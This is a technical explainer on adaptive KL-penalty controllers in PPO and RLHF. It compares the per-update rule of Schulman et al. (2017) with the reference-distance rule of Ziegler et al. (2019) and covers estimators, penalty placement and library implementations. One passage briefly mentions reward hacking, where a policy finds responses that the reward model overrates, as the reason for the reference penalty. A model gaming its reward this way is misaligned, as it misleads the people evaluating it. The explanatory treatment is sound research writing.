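# Adaptive KL coefficient controllers and which divergence they target

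## The policies and divergences in a PPO training run

During training, an adaptive KL coefficient controller adjusts the coefficient, usually written $\beta$, that sets how heavily a penalty counts against the reward. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and discourages the model from moving too far from some earlier version of itself. Nobody knows in advance which $\beta$ will hold the divergence at a chosen size, so the controller measures the divergence and adjusts $\beta$ accordingly.

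Two rules for adjusting the KL coefficient $\beta$ are both called "adaptive KL". Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, adapt $\beta$ to how far each round of training moves the model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, adapt it to how far the model has moved from the original model, which stays fixed for the whole run. The two distances can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and holding one steady does not keep the other steady.

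### One round of training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on scores from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which responses people prefer. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is a policy, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one) given the prompt and the text so far. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in the 2017 paper, became the standard algorithm for this training. One round has four steps.

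1. A snapshot of the model, the previous policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$, writes responses to a batch of prompts. The training code stores the log-probability of every token it picks. At this moment the snapshot and the model in training, the current policy $\pi_\theta$, are identical.
2. The reward model scores each response. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, writes nothing. It only computes the probability it would have given to the same tokens.
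3. The optimizer takes one or more gradient steps on the batch. The current policy now moves away from the snapshot, and for each token the code tracks the ratio $\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{old}}$.
4. The snapshot takes over the current policy's weights and the next round begins. The reference model stays as it was.

The ratio in the third step corrects for the batch having come from a slightly outdated policy. PPO multiplies this ratio by the advantage, an estimate of how much better a token turned out than expected. Without a constraint, this objective rewards very large changes to the policy. Schulman and colleagues' main remedy is clipping, which removes the incentive to push the ratio outside an interval such as 0.8 to 1.2. Clipping involves only the current and previous policies, and it does not strictly limit KL divergence, as *OR Else* (2026) points out in proposing a smooth replacement.

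The current policy can move further from the snapshot when training takes more gradient steps on each batch. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch, with one step per pass. Lambert writes in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one to four steps is common, though DAPO takes sixteen. He also reports that the Tülu 3 models used four steps at the smaller sizes and one at 405 billion parameters to keep training stable. With a single step, the ratio is exactly 1 when the optimizer uses it, so clipping never takes effect and the penalty towards the reference model is the main constraint on the policy.

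In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) explain that the penalty for diverging from the reference model counters reward hacking, where the policy finds responses that the reward model overrates, while the limit around the previous policy keeps a single update from badly damaging the model. They also argue that the two limits together become too restrictive as training proceeds, because the policy has to stay near both models. They tested PPO with penalties on both divergences on a helpfulness task, and a judge model preferred its answers to those of standard PPO in 58.5% of comparisons without clipping and 60.4% with it. The trade-off between reward and KL to the reference also improved, so the gain does not come only from letting the policy move further from the reference model.

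Even careful writers use the names of these policies inconsistently. He et al. call the snapshot "the current policy". Lambert warns readers of his PPO code that "reference policy" there means the log-probabilities from sampling time, not the reference model. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) uses "reference policy" for both the previous iterate in classical PPO and the initial fine-tuned model in RLHF, which is accurate but gives the term two meanings. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the KL term as "the trust region of RLHF", although in PPO's lineage a trust region is a neighbourhood of the previous policy. A copy of older logging notes for TRL, Hugging Face's training library, says the penalty towards the reference model keeps the new policy close to the "old policy", which would lead a reader who took it literally to pick the wrong controller.

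### Two divergences from three distributions

For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes its value, because the first distribution supplies the weights in the sum. The reference controller of Ziegler and colleagues uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, the KL to the reference. The update controller of Schulman and colleagues uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, the KL per update.

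Take a vocabulary of three tokens and a single position in a text. The reference model gives the tokens probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). After some training the previous policy gives (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), and one more update brings the current policy to (0.72, 0.19, 0.09). Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = 0.72\log\tfrac{0.72}{0.5} + 0.19\log\tfrac{0.19}{0.3} + 0.09\log\tfrac{0.09}{0.2} \approx 0.104 \text{ nats},$$

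$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = 0.70\log\tfrac{0.70}{0.72} + 0.20\log\tfrac{0.20}{0.19} + 0.10\log\tfrac{0.10}{0.09} \approx 0.001 \text{ nats}.$$

The first divergence is roughly a hundred times the second. Direction matters much less than the choice of policies. Reversing the first divergence gives 0.114 instead of 0.104, and reversing the second changes it by about 2%. Clipping would not have changed this update, because the three ratios (1.03, 0.95 and 0.90) are all within the clipping range.

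KL divergences do not add up along a path. Before the update, the KL to the reference was 0.085 nats. The update moved the policy only 0.001 nats from the snapshot but raised the KL to the reference by 0.019 nats. For small steps, KL grows with the square of the distance from its starting point, so a short step adds almost nothing to the KL from the snapshot, but adds noticeably to the KL to the reference if the policy has already moved in that direction. Many tiny updates can move the policy far from the reference.

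The KL per update can also be large while the KL to the reference stays the same. Suppose the next update took the current policy from (0.72, 0.19, 0.09) to (0.28, 0.47, 0.25). The KL to the reference would still be 0.104 nats, but the KL per update would be 0.416 nats, four hundred times that of the previous update. A controller that measures only the KL to the reference would get the same reading as before.

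### Per token or per response

The divergences of a response's tokens can be combined into one figure in two ways. Schulman and colleagues average over time steps, which for a language model gives a mean per token. Ziegler and colleagues use the log-ratio of the whole response, which is a sum over tokens because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. If every position in a 50-token response had the divergence of the example, the KL to the reference would be 0.104 nats as a mean and 5.2 nats as a sum. The KL to the reference is customarily reported as a sum and the KL per update as a mean, so if the KL per update is 0.001 per token, the gap between the two reported figures is about 5,000-fold, compared with about 100-fold when both are means.

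A KL target can't be interpreted without knowing its scale, such as whether the per-token KL is summed or averaged over a response. The sum rises when responses get longer, even if the policy is no further from the reference model at any token.

### Estimating KL from sampled tokens

An exact KL between two language models over whole responses would need a sum over every possible response, which is out of the question. Training code works instead from the log-probabilities of the tokens that the policy happened to sample. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, set out the three estimators now in general use. For a sample $x$ from $P$, and with $r = Q(x)/P(x)$, they are:

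- $k_1 = -\log r$, which has the right average but is negative for many samples;
- $k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2$, which is never negative but has a slightly wrong average;
- $k_3 = r - 1 - \log r$, which is never negative and has the right average.

For the KL to the reference in the three-token example, they take these values in nats:

| Estimator | First token sampled | Second token sampled | Third token sampled | Average over the current policy's samples |
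|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.365 | −0.457 | −0.799 | 0.104 |
| $k_2$ | 0.066 | 0.104 | 0.319 | 0.096 |
| $k_3$ | 0.059 | 0.122 | 0.424 | 0.104 |

Relative to the true value, $k_1$ is noisiest when the KL is small. Schulman compared two normal distributions with a true KL of 0.005 and found that the standard deviation of $k_1$ was 20 times the true value, against 1.42 times for $k_2$ and $k_3$, while the bias of $k_2$ was only 0.2%. At a true KL of 0.5, the three were about equally noisy, but $k_2$ was off by 25%. The KL per update and the KL to the reference therefore suit different estimators. In the example, a single-token $k_1$ estimate of the KL per update would have a standard deviation more than forty times the KL itself, and Lambert's PPO code logs the $k_2$ form for that comparison. The KL to the reference is larger, so $k_1$ averaged over a big batch is adequate.

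The samples also have to come from the right policy. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* documentation states that $k_3$ is unbiased only on tokens drawn from the distribution named as the sampling one. Both controllers meet this condition because of the KL directions they use. The previous policy generated the stored tokens, and it comes first in the KL per update. It was also the current policy at the time, and the current policy comes first in the KL to the reference, so that KL meets the condition if the code measures it before the gradient steps begin. If the code measures it on the same tokens afterwards, the result is slightly off.

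Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation lists the two quantities as separate metrics. `objective/kl` compares the current policy with the reference model, and `policy/approxkl_avg` compares consecutive policies. A note beside the second metric states that it is not the same as `objective/kl`.

### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

A penalty can enter training at two points. Ziegler and colleagues subtract it from the reward:

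$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $r$ the reward model's score. The optimizer treats the penalty as a plain number, like the score itself, and in the usual implementation that number does not change during the gradient steps on the batch. Schulman and colleagues place theirs in the loss, the function that the optimizer differentiates. For each token their objective is

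$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\,\hat A - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta),$$

with $\hat A$ the estimated advantage. The loss is the natural place for this penalty, because at scoring time the snapshot and the current policy coincide and their divergence is zero. For the same reason it exerts no force on the first gradient step and begins to bite only from the second.

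However, the position of a penalty does not determine which divergence it contains. For example, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), DeepSeek's variant of PPO, which compares each response with others to the same prompt, puts the KL to the reference in the loss.

Whether $\beta$ restrains the policy depends on which KL estimator is used and whether it is placed in the reward or the loss. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) derives the gradients for the KL to the reference with on-policy samples, and tests the combinations by training two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics. Only $k_1$ in the reward gives the correct gradient on average, and it trained stably. With $k_1$ in the loss, the average gradient is zero, and training was unstable. The $k_3$ estimator gives a biased gradient in both positions, but training collapsed only with it in the reward and was stable with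 it in the loss, which is the usual GRPO arrangement. The zero gradient is the serious problem for a controller, which could measure the KL and raise $\beta$ correctly without the penalty pulling the policy back on average.

### Feedback control

A feedback controller measures a quantity and adjusts something else to bring that quantity toward a target. The 2017 and 2019 rules both adjust a coefficient called $\beta$, but they measure different quantities, so they also differ in what target is sensible and in which penalty $\beta$ multiplies. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert presents the 2017 rule as an earlier form of the idea in the 2019 one. This is fair as a description of the control loop, but the measured quantity changed between the two papers.

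In both papers the target is a value to reach rather than a ceiling. When the measured KL is too high, $\beta$ rises and the penalty restrains the policy more. When it is too low, $\beta$ falls and the policy can move more freely, even if staying close was not a problem. But a lower $\beta$ only weakens the penalty, so if the reward doesn't push the policy to move, the KL can stay below its target while $\beta$ keeps shrinking.

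A controller given the wrong measurement ends up in a similar state. Suppose the target for the KL to the reference is 0.1 nats per token. In the three-token example, the correct reading is 0.104, so $\beta$ should barely change. If the code passes in the KL per update instead, the reading is 0.001, and the controller keeps lowering $\beta$, which weakens the penalty even though the policy was already close to the target.

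## PPO 2017: a penalty that adapts to the size of each update

The update controller comes from research on simulated robots, where a policy takes in a state, such as the angles and speeds of a robot's joints, and gives a probability distribution over actions, such as motor torques. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The further an update moves the policy from the snapshot that gathered the batch, the less useful the batch is for estimating how the new policy will perform.

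### The problem inherited from TRPO

In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) worked out how far an update can safely go. Their algorithm, TRPO, is PPO's direct predecessor. A new policy's expected return equals the previous policy's return plus the advantages of the new policy's actions, summed over the states the new policy visits. But the batch contains only states the previous policy visited, and its advantage estimates also describe the previous policy. Training therefore maximizes a surrogate, which combines the new policy's action probabilities with the previous policy's states. The surrogate matches the true return in value and slope at the previous policy, so a sufficiently small step that improves one also improves the other, but how small the step must be can't be determined from the slope.

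The 2015 paper answers this with a lower bound on the new policy's return $\eta$:

$$\eta(\pi_\theta) \;\ge\; L_{\text{old}}(\pi_\theta) - C \max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $L_{\text{old}}$ is the surrogate, $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. The two sides are equal when the policies are the same, so if the advantages are exact, an update that raises the right-hand side also raises the true return.

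The bound has the form of a KL penalty with coefficient $C$, but $C$ is far too large to use. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is 39,600 times the largest advantage. PPO's objective averages over time steps, whereas this surrogate sums over them, but even on PPO's scale the coefficient would be about 400 times the largest advantage. Schulman and colleagues noted in 2015 that such a penalty would make the steps very small. TRPO instead maximizes the surrogate subject to a hard limit on the KL per update. In theory, the limit should apply at every state, but that would be impractical, so TRPO limits the average KL over states. This performed about as well in their experiments.

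Schulman and colleagues designed PPO in 2017 to match TRPO's reliability using ordinary gradient steps. TRPO needs a more complicated optimization method, and it does not work with dropout or with a network that shares parameters between the policy and the value function (the part that predicts future reward). A KL penalty avoids these problems but requires choosing a coefficient, $\beta$. Schulman and colleagues write that it is hard to find a single value that works well across different problems, or even within one problem, because its characteristics change during learning.

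For small updates, the surrogate's gain grows in proportion to the step size, while the KL grows with its square. If training fully optimizes the penalized objective, the KL per update is proportional to the square of the advantages' scale, divided by $\beta^2$. Doubling every advantage while keeping $\beta$ the same therefore quadruples the KL per update. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) found that the standard deviation of the advantages fell rapidly and then flattened during training on some robot tasks, but gradually rose on others. Many implementations rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which reduces the problem.

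### The rule

The penalized objective, equation 8 in the PPO paper, is the probability ratio times the advantage, minus $\beta$ times the KL per update, averaged over the time steps in the batch. The training code makes several passes over the batch with this objective. It then computes $d$, the average KL per update, and compares it with the target $d_{\text{targ}}$:

- if $d < d_{\text{targ}}/1.5$, it halves $\beta$;
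- if $d > 1.5\,d_{\text{targ}}$, it doubles $\beta$;
- otherwise it leaves $\beta$ alone.

With a target of 0.01 nats, $\beta$ stays the same while $d$ is between about 0.0067 and 0.015. The paper's robot policies are Gaussian, and the KL between Gaussians has an exact formula, so the controller doesn't rely on the noisy single-sample estimates common with language models.

The new $\beta$ applies only to the next update, so the controller does not undo an update that goes too far. Schulman and colleagues report that updates well off the target were rare and that $\beta$ adjusted quickly. They chose the constants 1.5 and 2 heuristically and found that results were not very sensitive to them. They also found that the starting value of $\beta$ hardly matters, which makes sense given the number of updates in a run. At the 2,000 time steps per update that Hsu and colleagues used, a run of one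 million steps has 500 updates, and the controller needs as few as five to correct a $\beta$ that starts 32 times too low.

*Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that a KL penalty implicitly defines a trust region of some size. With a fixed $\beta$, the user doesn't know that size in advance. With the adaptive controller, the user chooses the size and the controller searches for a $\beta$ that produces it. The clipped objective defines no formal trust region, but there is a separate theoretical guarantee that it too improves the policy steadily.

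The KL per update restarts from zero because training takes a new snapshot after every update, so the controller does not track how far the policy has moved in total. Suppose a Gaussian policy of fixed width makes ten updates of exactly 0.01 nats each. If all ten shift its mean in the same direction, the policy ends up 1 nat from where it began, because ten times the distance gives a hundred times the KL. If the shifts cancel out, the policy ends up where it started. The controller gets the same ten readings in both cases and leaves $\beta$ unchanged.

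### The 2017 experiment

Schulman and colleagues compared the penalty with clipping on seven simulated robot tasks in the MuJoCo physics engine: HalfCheetah, Hopper, InvertedDoublePendulum, InvertedPendulum, Reacher, Swimmer and Walker2d. The policy was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. They trained each setting for one million time steps on every task with three random seeds, for a total of 21 runs per setting. A run's score was its average total reward over the last 100 episodes, rescaled for each task so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. In the adaptive runs, $\beta$ started at 1.

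| Method | Setting | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping or penalty | | −0.39 |
| Clipping | range 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.76 |
| Clipping | range 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping | range 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.70 |
| Adaptive $\beta$ | target 0.003 | 0.68 |
| Adaptive $\beta$ | target 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Adaptive $\beta$ | target 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Fixed $\beta$ | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| Fixed $\beta$ | 1 | 0.71 |
| Fixed $\beta$ | 3 | 0.72 |
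| Fixed $\beta$ | 10 | 0.69 |

The clearest result is that updates need some restraint. Without any, the HalfCheetah policy became much worse than a random one and pulled the average score below zero. Clipping the probability ratio at 0.2 (a range of 0.8 to 1.2) scored highest, and the authors kept the adaptive penalty as a baseline. But clipping at 0.3 scored lower than the best setting of either the fixed or the adaptive penalty, so clipping also needed tuning.

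The best adaptive setting beat the best fixed $\beta$ by only 0.02, which is too little to rank them. Each task had three seeds, the table has no error bars, and moving the adaptive target from 0.01 to 0.003 changed the score by 0.06. The tested fixed values of $\beta$ from 1 to 10 all scored between 0.69 and 0.72, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that a fixed coefficient is not sufficient.

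The experiment also does not show that adaptation is useless. An average over seven tasks could hide a $\beta$ that suits one task and harms another, and the scores measure final reward, not how closely the KL per update followed its target. The better argument for the controller is that the user chooses a KL target instead of $\beta$. If someone multiplies all the rewards by ten and the code doesn't rescale the advantages, a good fixed $\beta$ becomes a bad one, while a target of 0.01 nats means the same as before. The paper includes no test of this.

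### The same measurement in other early systems

Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) used the adaptive penalty at a much larger scale in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*. They trained simulated bodies, including a humanoid with 28 degrees of freedom, to run, jump and climb over obstacle courses, mainly by rewarding forward progress. They took PPO from a 2016 conference tutorial by Abbeel and Schulman. In their pseudocode, the two thresholds and the adjustment factor are free parameters.

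Heess and colleagues also added two safeguards that work during an update. The first is an extra penalty that starts when the KL per update passes twice the target and grows with the square of the excess. It resembles a term in Schulman's public code from 2016. The second ends training on the batch if the KL passes four times the target. These safeguards were needed because the coefficient rule can only react after the update is over. The method performed about as well as TRPO on three benchmark tasks. However, they did not compare it with clipping or a fixed coefficient, so their results don't show how much the controller contributed and how much the safeguards did.

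One baseline in the PPO paper is a simple policy gradient method that has no KL penalty and adapts its learning rate instead. In a footnote, Schulman and colleagues explain that the learning rate changes after each batch according to the KL between the original and updated policies, using a rule similar to the one for $\beta$. Both rules regulate the KL per update, one by changing the weight of the penalty and the other by changing the size of the optimizer's steps. PPO with clipping beat this baseline and the other earlier methods on almost all of the robot tasks.

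### RLlib's version

RLlib, the reinforcement learning library of the distributed computing framework Ray, uses clipping and the adaptive penalty together. Its current source code sets the clipping range to 0.7 to 1.3, the initial $\beta$ to 0.2 and the KL target to 0.01. By default, it makes 30 passes over 4,000 time steps in minibatches of 128, or about 940 gradient steps per batch, so the current policy has many chances to move away from the previous one. Ray's loss code computes the KL from the previous policy to the current one, as in the PPO paper, and PyTorch's *KLPENPPOLoss* uses the same direction and default target.

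In the RLlib forum thread *Tradeoff between*, andoma asked why an agent needs settings for both clipping and the KL penalty. Another member correctly replied that the PPO paper doesn't make them exclusive. The paper offers the penalty as an alternative to clipping or an addition to it. But none of the settings in the 2017 table combines them, so those scores don't show whether the combination helps.

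Clipping and the KL penalty also affect each other, because the controller measures the KL of the whole update, which clipping has already restrained. If clipping alone keeps the KL below the controller's lower threshold, $\beta$ halves after every update until the penalty has practically no effect. A user can also switch the penalty off by setting $\beta$ to zero. Because the rule only multiplies $\beta$, it cannot raise $\beta$ again.

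RLlib's constants differ from the paper's. It multiplies $\beta$ by 1.5 when the KL per update is more than twice the target, and halves it when the KL is less than half the target. With a target of 0.01 nats, the two rules respond as follows:

| KL per update | PPO paper | RLlib |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | halve $\beta$ | halve $\beta$ |
| 0.006 | halve $\beta$ | no change |
| 0.012 | no change | no change |
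| 0.018 | double $\beta$ | no change |
| 0.030 | double $\beta$ | multiply $\beta$ by 1.5 |

RLlib leaves $\beta$ unchanged over a wider range of KL values than the paper's rule does, and it lowers $\beta$ faster than it raises it. After one halving, $\beta$ needs nearly two increases to recover. If $\beta$ starts 32 times too low, RLlib takes nine updates to correct it, compared with five under the paper's rule. Whether $\beta$ oscillates under either set of constants depends on how strongly the KL responds to $\beta$.

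A user asked about the mismatch in a forum thread, *Diffrences between the PPO implementation and the origonal PPO paper*. A maintainer replied that they did not know the reason, that the difference was marginal, and that changing the rule might break users' baselines and tuned configurations. In another reply, someone guessed that the code followed an earlier version of the PPO paper. This is plausible, because Heess and colleagues also worked from a version that predated the paper. Nobody in the thread compared the two rules experimentally, but the PPO paper's remark that the constants matter little supports leaving them unchanged.

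Neither set of constants can handle a measured KL that is not a valid number, which can happen when an action's probability gets close to zero. Ray's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, an earlier copy of the source code, logs a warning that this will probably destabilize training. The suggested remedies are setting $\beta$ to zero or adding a stronger bonus for random behaviour. In the version of the rule quoted in the forum thread, an invalid value is neither above the upper threshold nor below the lower one, so $\beta$ stays the same.

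### Does the direction of the KL matter?

The 2017 objective contains $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which Hsu and colleagues call the forward direction. Theoretical work on PPO mostly uses the reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}})$, because it makes each update a step of mirror descent, an optimization method with known convergence guarantees. TRPO's bound holds for either direction, because its proof first measures the gap between the policies with total variation distance, which is symmetric, and KL is large enough in both directions to replace it.

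Hsu and colleagues knew of no earlier experiment that compared the two KL directions in PPO, so they ran one. On MuJoCo tasks, with ten runs per task, the direction made no significant difference to the reward. The two KL values were almost identical throughout training, with a correlation close to 1. Because $\beta$ was fixed at 3.0, the experiment tested the penalty, not the controller, but an update controller would have received nearly the same readings from either direction.

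The gradients they derived show when the two KL directions would behave differently. Let $r$ be the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities. On average over the batch, the forward penalty pushes back on that action with a strength of $\beta\,|r - 1|$, and the reverse penalty with a strength of $\beta\, r\,|\log r|$. At $r = 1.2$ these are $0.20\beta$ and $0.22\beta$. At $r = 10$ they are $9\beta$ and $23\beta$, so the reverse penalty resists a large increase in probability much more strongly. At $r = 0.1$ they are $0.9\beta$ and $0.23\beta$, so the forward penalty resists a large decrease more strongly. PPO's updates normally keep the ratios near 1, where the choice of direction makes little difference.

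The reverse direction had a slight advantage in an artificial problem with up to 100 discrete actions. Half of the actions gave no reward, almost all the others gave about 0.5, and one gave 1. With 100 actions, PPO with clipping settled on a mediocre action in about half of the runs, because it kept raising the probability of the mediocre actions before it had sampled the best one. PPO with a KL penalty reliably found the best action. With a learning rate 100 times lower, clipping still failed in 15% of runs, while the reverse penalty succeeded in all 20. With 1,000 actions, the penalty succeeded in about 30% of runs and clipping in fewer than 10%.

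These results weaken the 2017 ranking of clipping above the penalty. Hsu and colleagues argue that clipping has an advantage only on MuJoCo tasks with Gaussian policies. When they replaced the Gaussian with a beta distribution, which keeps actions within fixed limits, the KL penalty matched or beat clipping on most tasks, though not on the humanoid. A language model chooses from many more discrete actions than their artificial problem had, but pretraining already concentrates most of its probability on a few plausible tokens, so the result may not carry over.

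### Enforcing the limit on every update

Hsu and colleagues also explain a weakness of clipping that the penalty does not share. One large gradient step can carry a ratio far outside the clipping range, and then nothing pulls it back. With a KL penalty, the next gradient steps pull the policy back towards the snapshot, and they pull harder the further it has moved. The policy may still be over the limit when the update ends.

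Zentner, Huang and colleagues (2023) set out to provide that guarantee in *Guaranteed Trust Region Optimization via Two-Phase KL Penalization*. They found that a penalty alone is "nearly sufficient" to enforce a trust region if $\beta$ adapts fast enough. Their algorithm, FixPO, adjusts $\beta$ after every minibatch, whereas the 2017 rule adjusts it once per batch. It also uses the largest KL at any state in the minibatch rather than the average, as TRPO's original bound does. This KL runs in the reverse direction, from the current policy to the previous one. FixPO targets a third of the permitted maximum to leave a margin.

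A second stage, the fixup phase, then checks every state in the batch. If any state is over the limit, the optimizer takes a step that reduces only the KL, ignoring the reward, and repeats the check until every state passes. On the Walker2d task, this added 5 to 10 gradient steps to the 160 in the main phase. With no margin below the limit, the fixup phase often needed more than 100 steps and the reward was lower. The guarantee covers only the states in the batch, and Zentner and colleagues cannot prove that the phase always ends, though they give reasons to expect it to.

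Removing the fixup phase raised the reward on most tasks, but some runs then did poorly because the penalty did not reliably enforce the limit. The phase therefore lowers average reward somewhat but makes results more consistent between runs, which matters more when a run is too expensive to repeat.

Zentner and colleagues also tried a fixed $\beta$ of 10 while keeping the fixup phase. It did very well on HalfCheetah and moderately well elsewhere, but some runs needed many corrective steps, and the reward sometimes dropped sharply. They could choose 10 only because they had seen the adaptive version settle between 5 and 20. This suggests that the gap in the 2017 table is small because a fixed coefficient can come close to an adaptive one once someone has found a good value. With the controller, the user doesn't have to search for that value.

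Strict enforcement can also hold learning back. When Zentner and colleagues trained one policy on several tasks at once and applied the limit across all of them, the policy could not make progress on more than one task at a time. They suggested giving each task its own $\beta$ but had not yet tried it.

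## Ziegler et al. 2019: a penalty that adapts to distance from the original model

A language model can drift into nonsense through many small updates, even if none does much damage on its own. Ziegler and colleagues use a penalty to limit this drift. They fine-tuned the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue book passages in a happy or vividly descriptive style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts.

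### What the penalty is for

The policy's modified reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the reward model's score $r(x,y)$ minus $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability of $y$ to the reference model's. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the reward model so that its scores on the reference model's responses had mean 0 and variance 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, each nat of KL therefore lowers the average modified reward by a tenth of a standard deviation of those scores.

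They give three purposes for the penalty:

- It acts as an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its responses varied. This follows from the definition, because $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $\beta$ times the policy's entropy plus $\beta$ times the average log-probability that the reference model gives to the policy's responses.
- It keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. A reward model that has only seen comparisons of the original model's text may score very different text badly.
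- In the style tasks, it is part of the definition of the task. The labelers judged style, and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues made the reference model by fine-tuning GPT-2 on books, then sharpening its distribution by dividing its logits (the scores that determine token probabilities) by a temperature of 0.7. The policy started from the same sharpened model, so the KL started at zero. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reproduction of OpenAI's released code, reports that without this scaling the KL rose faster than expected and performance deteriorated.

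### The rule

Ziegler and colleagues adapted $\beta$ because runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs to the reference, which made them hard to compare. A run that has moved further from the reference model can have a higher reward for that reason alone. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL. After every batch they took the measured KL to the reference, $\mathrm{KL}_t$, computed the error

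$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}} - 1,\; -0.2,\; 0.2\right)$$

and multiplied $\beta$ by $1 + K_\beta e_t$.

The error $e_t$ is the relative distance from the target, cut off at 20% in either direction. This cut-off is separate from PPO's clipping of probability ratios. With a gain $K_\beta$ of 0.1, $\beta$ changes by at most 2% per update, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. The 2017 rule can double $\beta$ after a single update. The 2019 rule is even slower close to the target. If the KL stays 5% too high, doubling $\beta$ takes about 139 updates. The style runs were long enough for such slow changes, since two million episodes (prompt-response pairs) in batches of 1,024 make about 1,950 updates.

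Ziegler and colleagues call the rule a "log-space proportional controller". The change in $\log\beta$ is indeed roughly proportional to the error, but $\beta$ itself depends on every error since the start of training:

$$\log \beta_t \approx \log \beta_0 + K_\beta \sum_{s<t} e_s.$$

In control theory, this is integral control. When the error reaches zero, $\beta$ keeps its current value, so the KL can settle on the target whatever $\beta$ that requires. A proportional controller would set $\log\beta$ from the present error alone, so $\beta$ would return to its starting value whenever the KL reached the target. If keeping the KL at the target required a larger $\beta$ than that, the KL would settle above the target.

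Accumulated error also makes overshoot more likely. The KL is zero at the start of training, so $\beta$ falls by 2% per update until the KL comes within 20% of the target. If that takes 100 updates, $\beta$ drops to 13% of its starting value. When the KL passes the target, $\beta$ may be much too low, and it can rise by at most 2% per update.

### A separate limit on each update

Ziegler and colleagues also used PPO's clipping. They trained with the PPO2 implementation and left most settings at their defaults, which include a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. Clipping discouraged large single updates, while the penalty and its controller regulated the total distance from the reference model.

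In the reproduction, the KL per update was about 0.0004 nats per token during the first steps of training with OpenAI's original optimizer, and clipping affected fewer than 0.5% of tokens. The target for the KL to the reference was 6 nats per response, or 0.25 nats per token for the 24-token responses, more than 600 times the KL per update.

Hugging Face also made larger updates by accident, because PyTorch's version of the Adam optimizer handles a small numerical constant differently from TensorFlow's. At first this made the KL per update about six times larger. With a bigger GPT-2 model, the KL to the reference then spiked during training, reaching 17.5 nats in one run, almost three times the target. A controller that changes $\beta$ by a percent or two per update cannot prevent such a spike, so something else, such as clipping and a suitable optimizer, has to keep the updates small.

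The same post wrongly says the adaptive coefficient responds to the KL between "the current policy and the previous policy", which is the 2017 measurement. At 0.0004 nats per token, the KL per update is about 0.01 nats for a whole response, far below a target of 6.

### Episodes and a horizon in the released code

OpenAI's code has no parameter for the gain $K_\beta$. It computes

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta\left(1 + \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}} - 1,\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right)\frac{n}{h}\right),$$

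where $n$ is the number of episodes in the batch and $h$ is a constant called the horizon. For the style tasks, Hugging Face lists a starting $\beta$ of 0.15, a target of 6 nats and a horizon of 10,000.

With batches of 1,024 episodes, $n/h$ is 0.1024, which is very close to the paper's gain of 0.1, and $\beta$ needs about 34 updates to double. With batches of 512, $n/h$ is 0.0512 and doubling takes about 68 updates, which is still about 35,000 episodes. The horizon therefore fixes how fast $\beta$ can change per episode, whatever the batch size.

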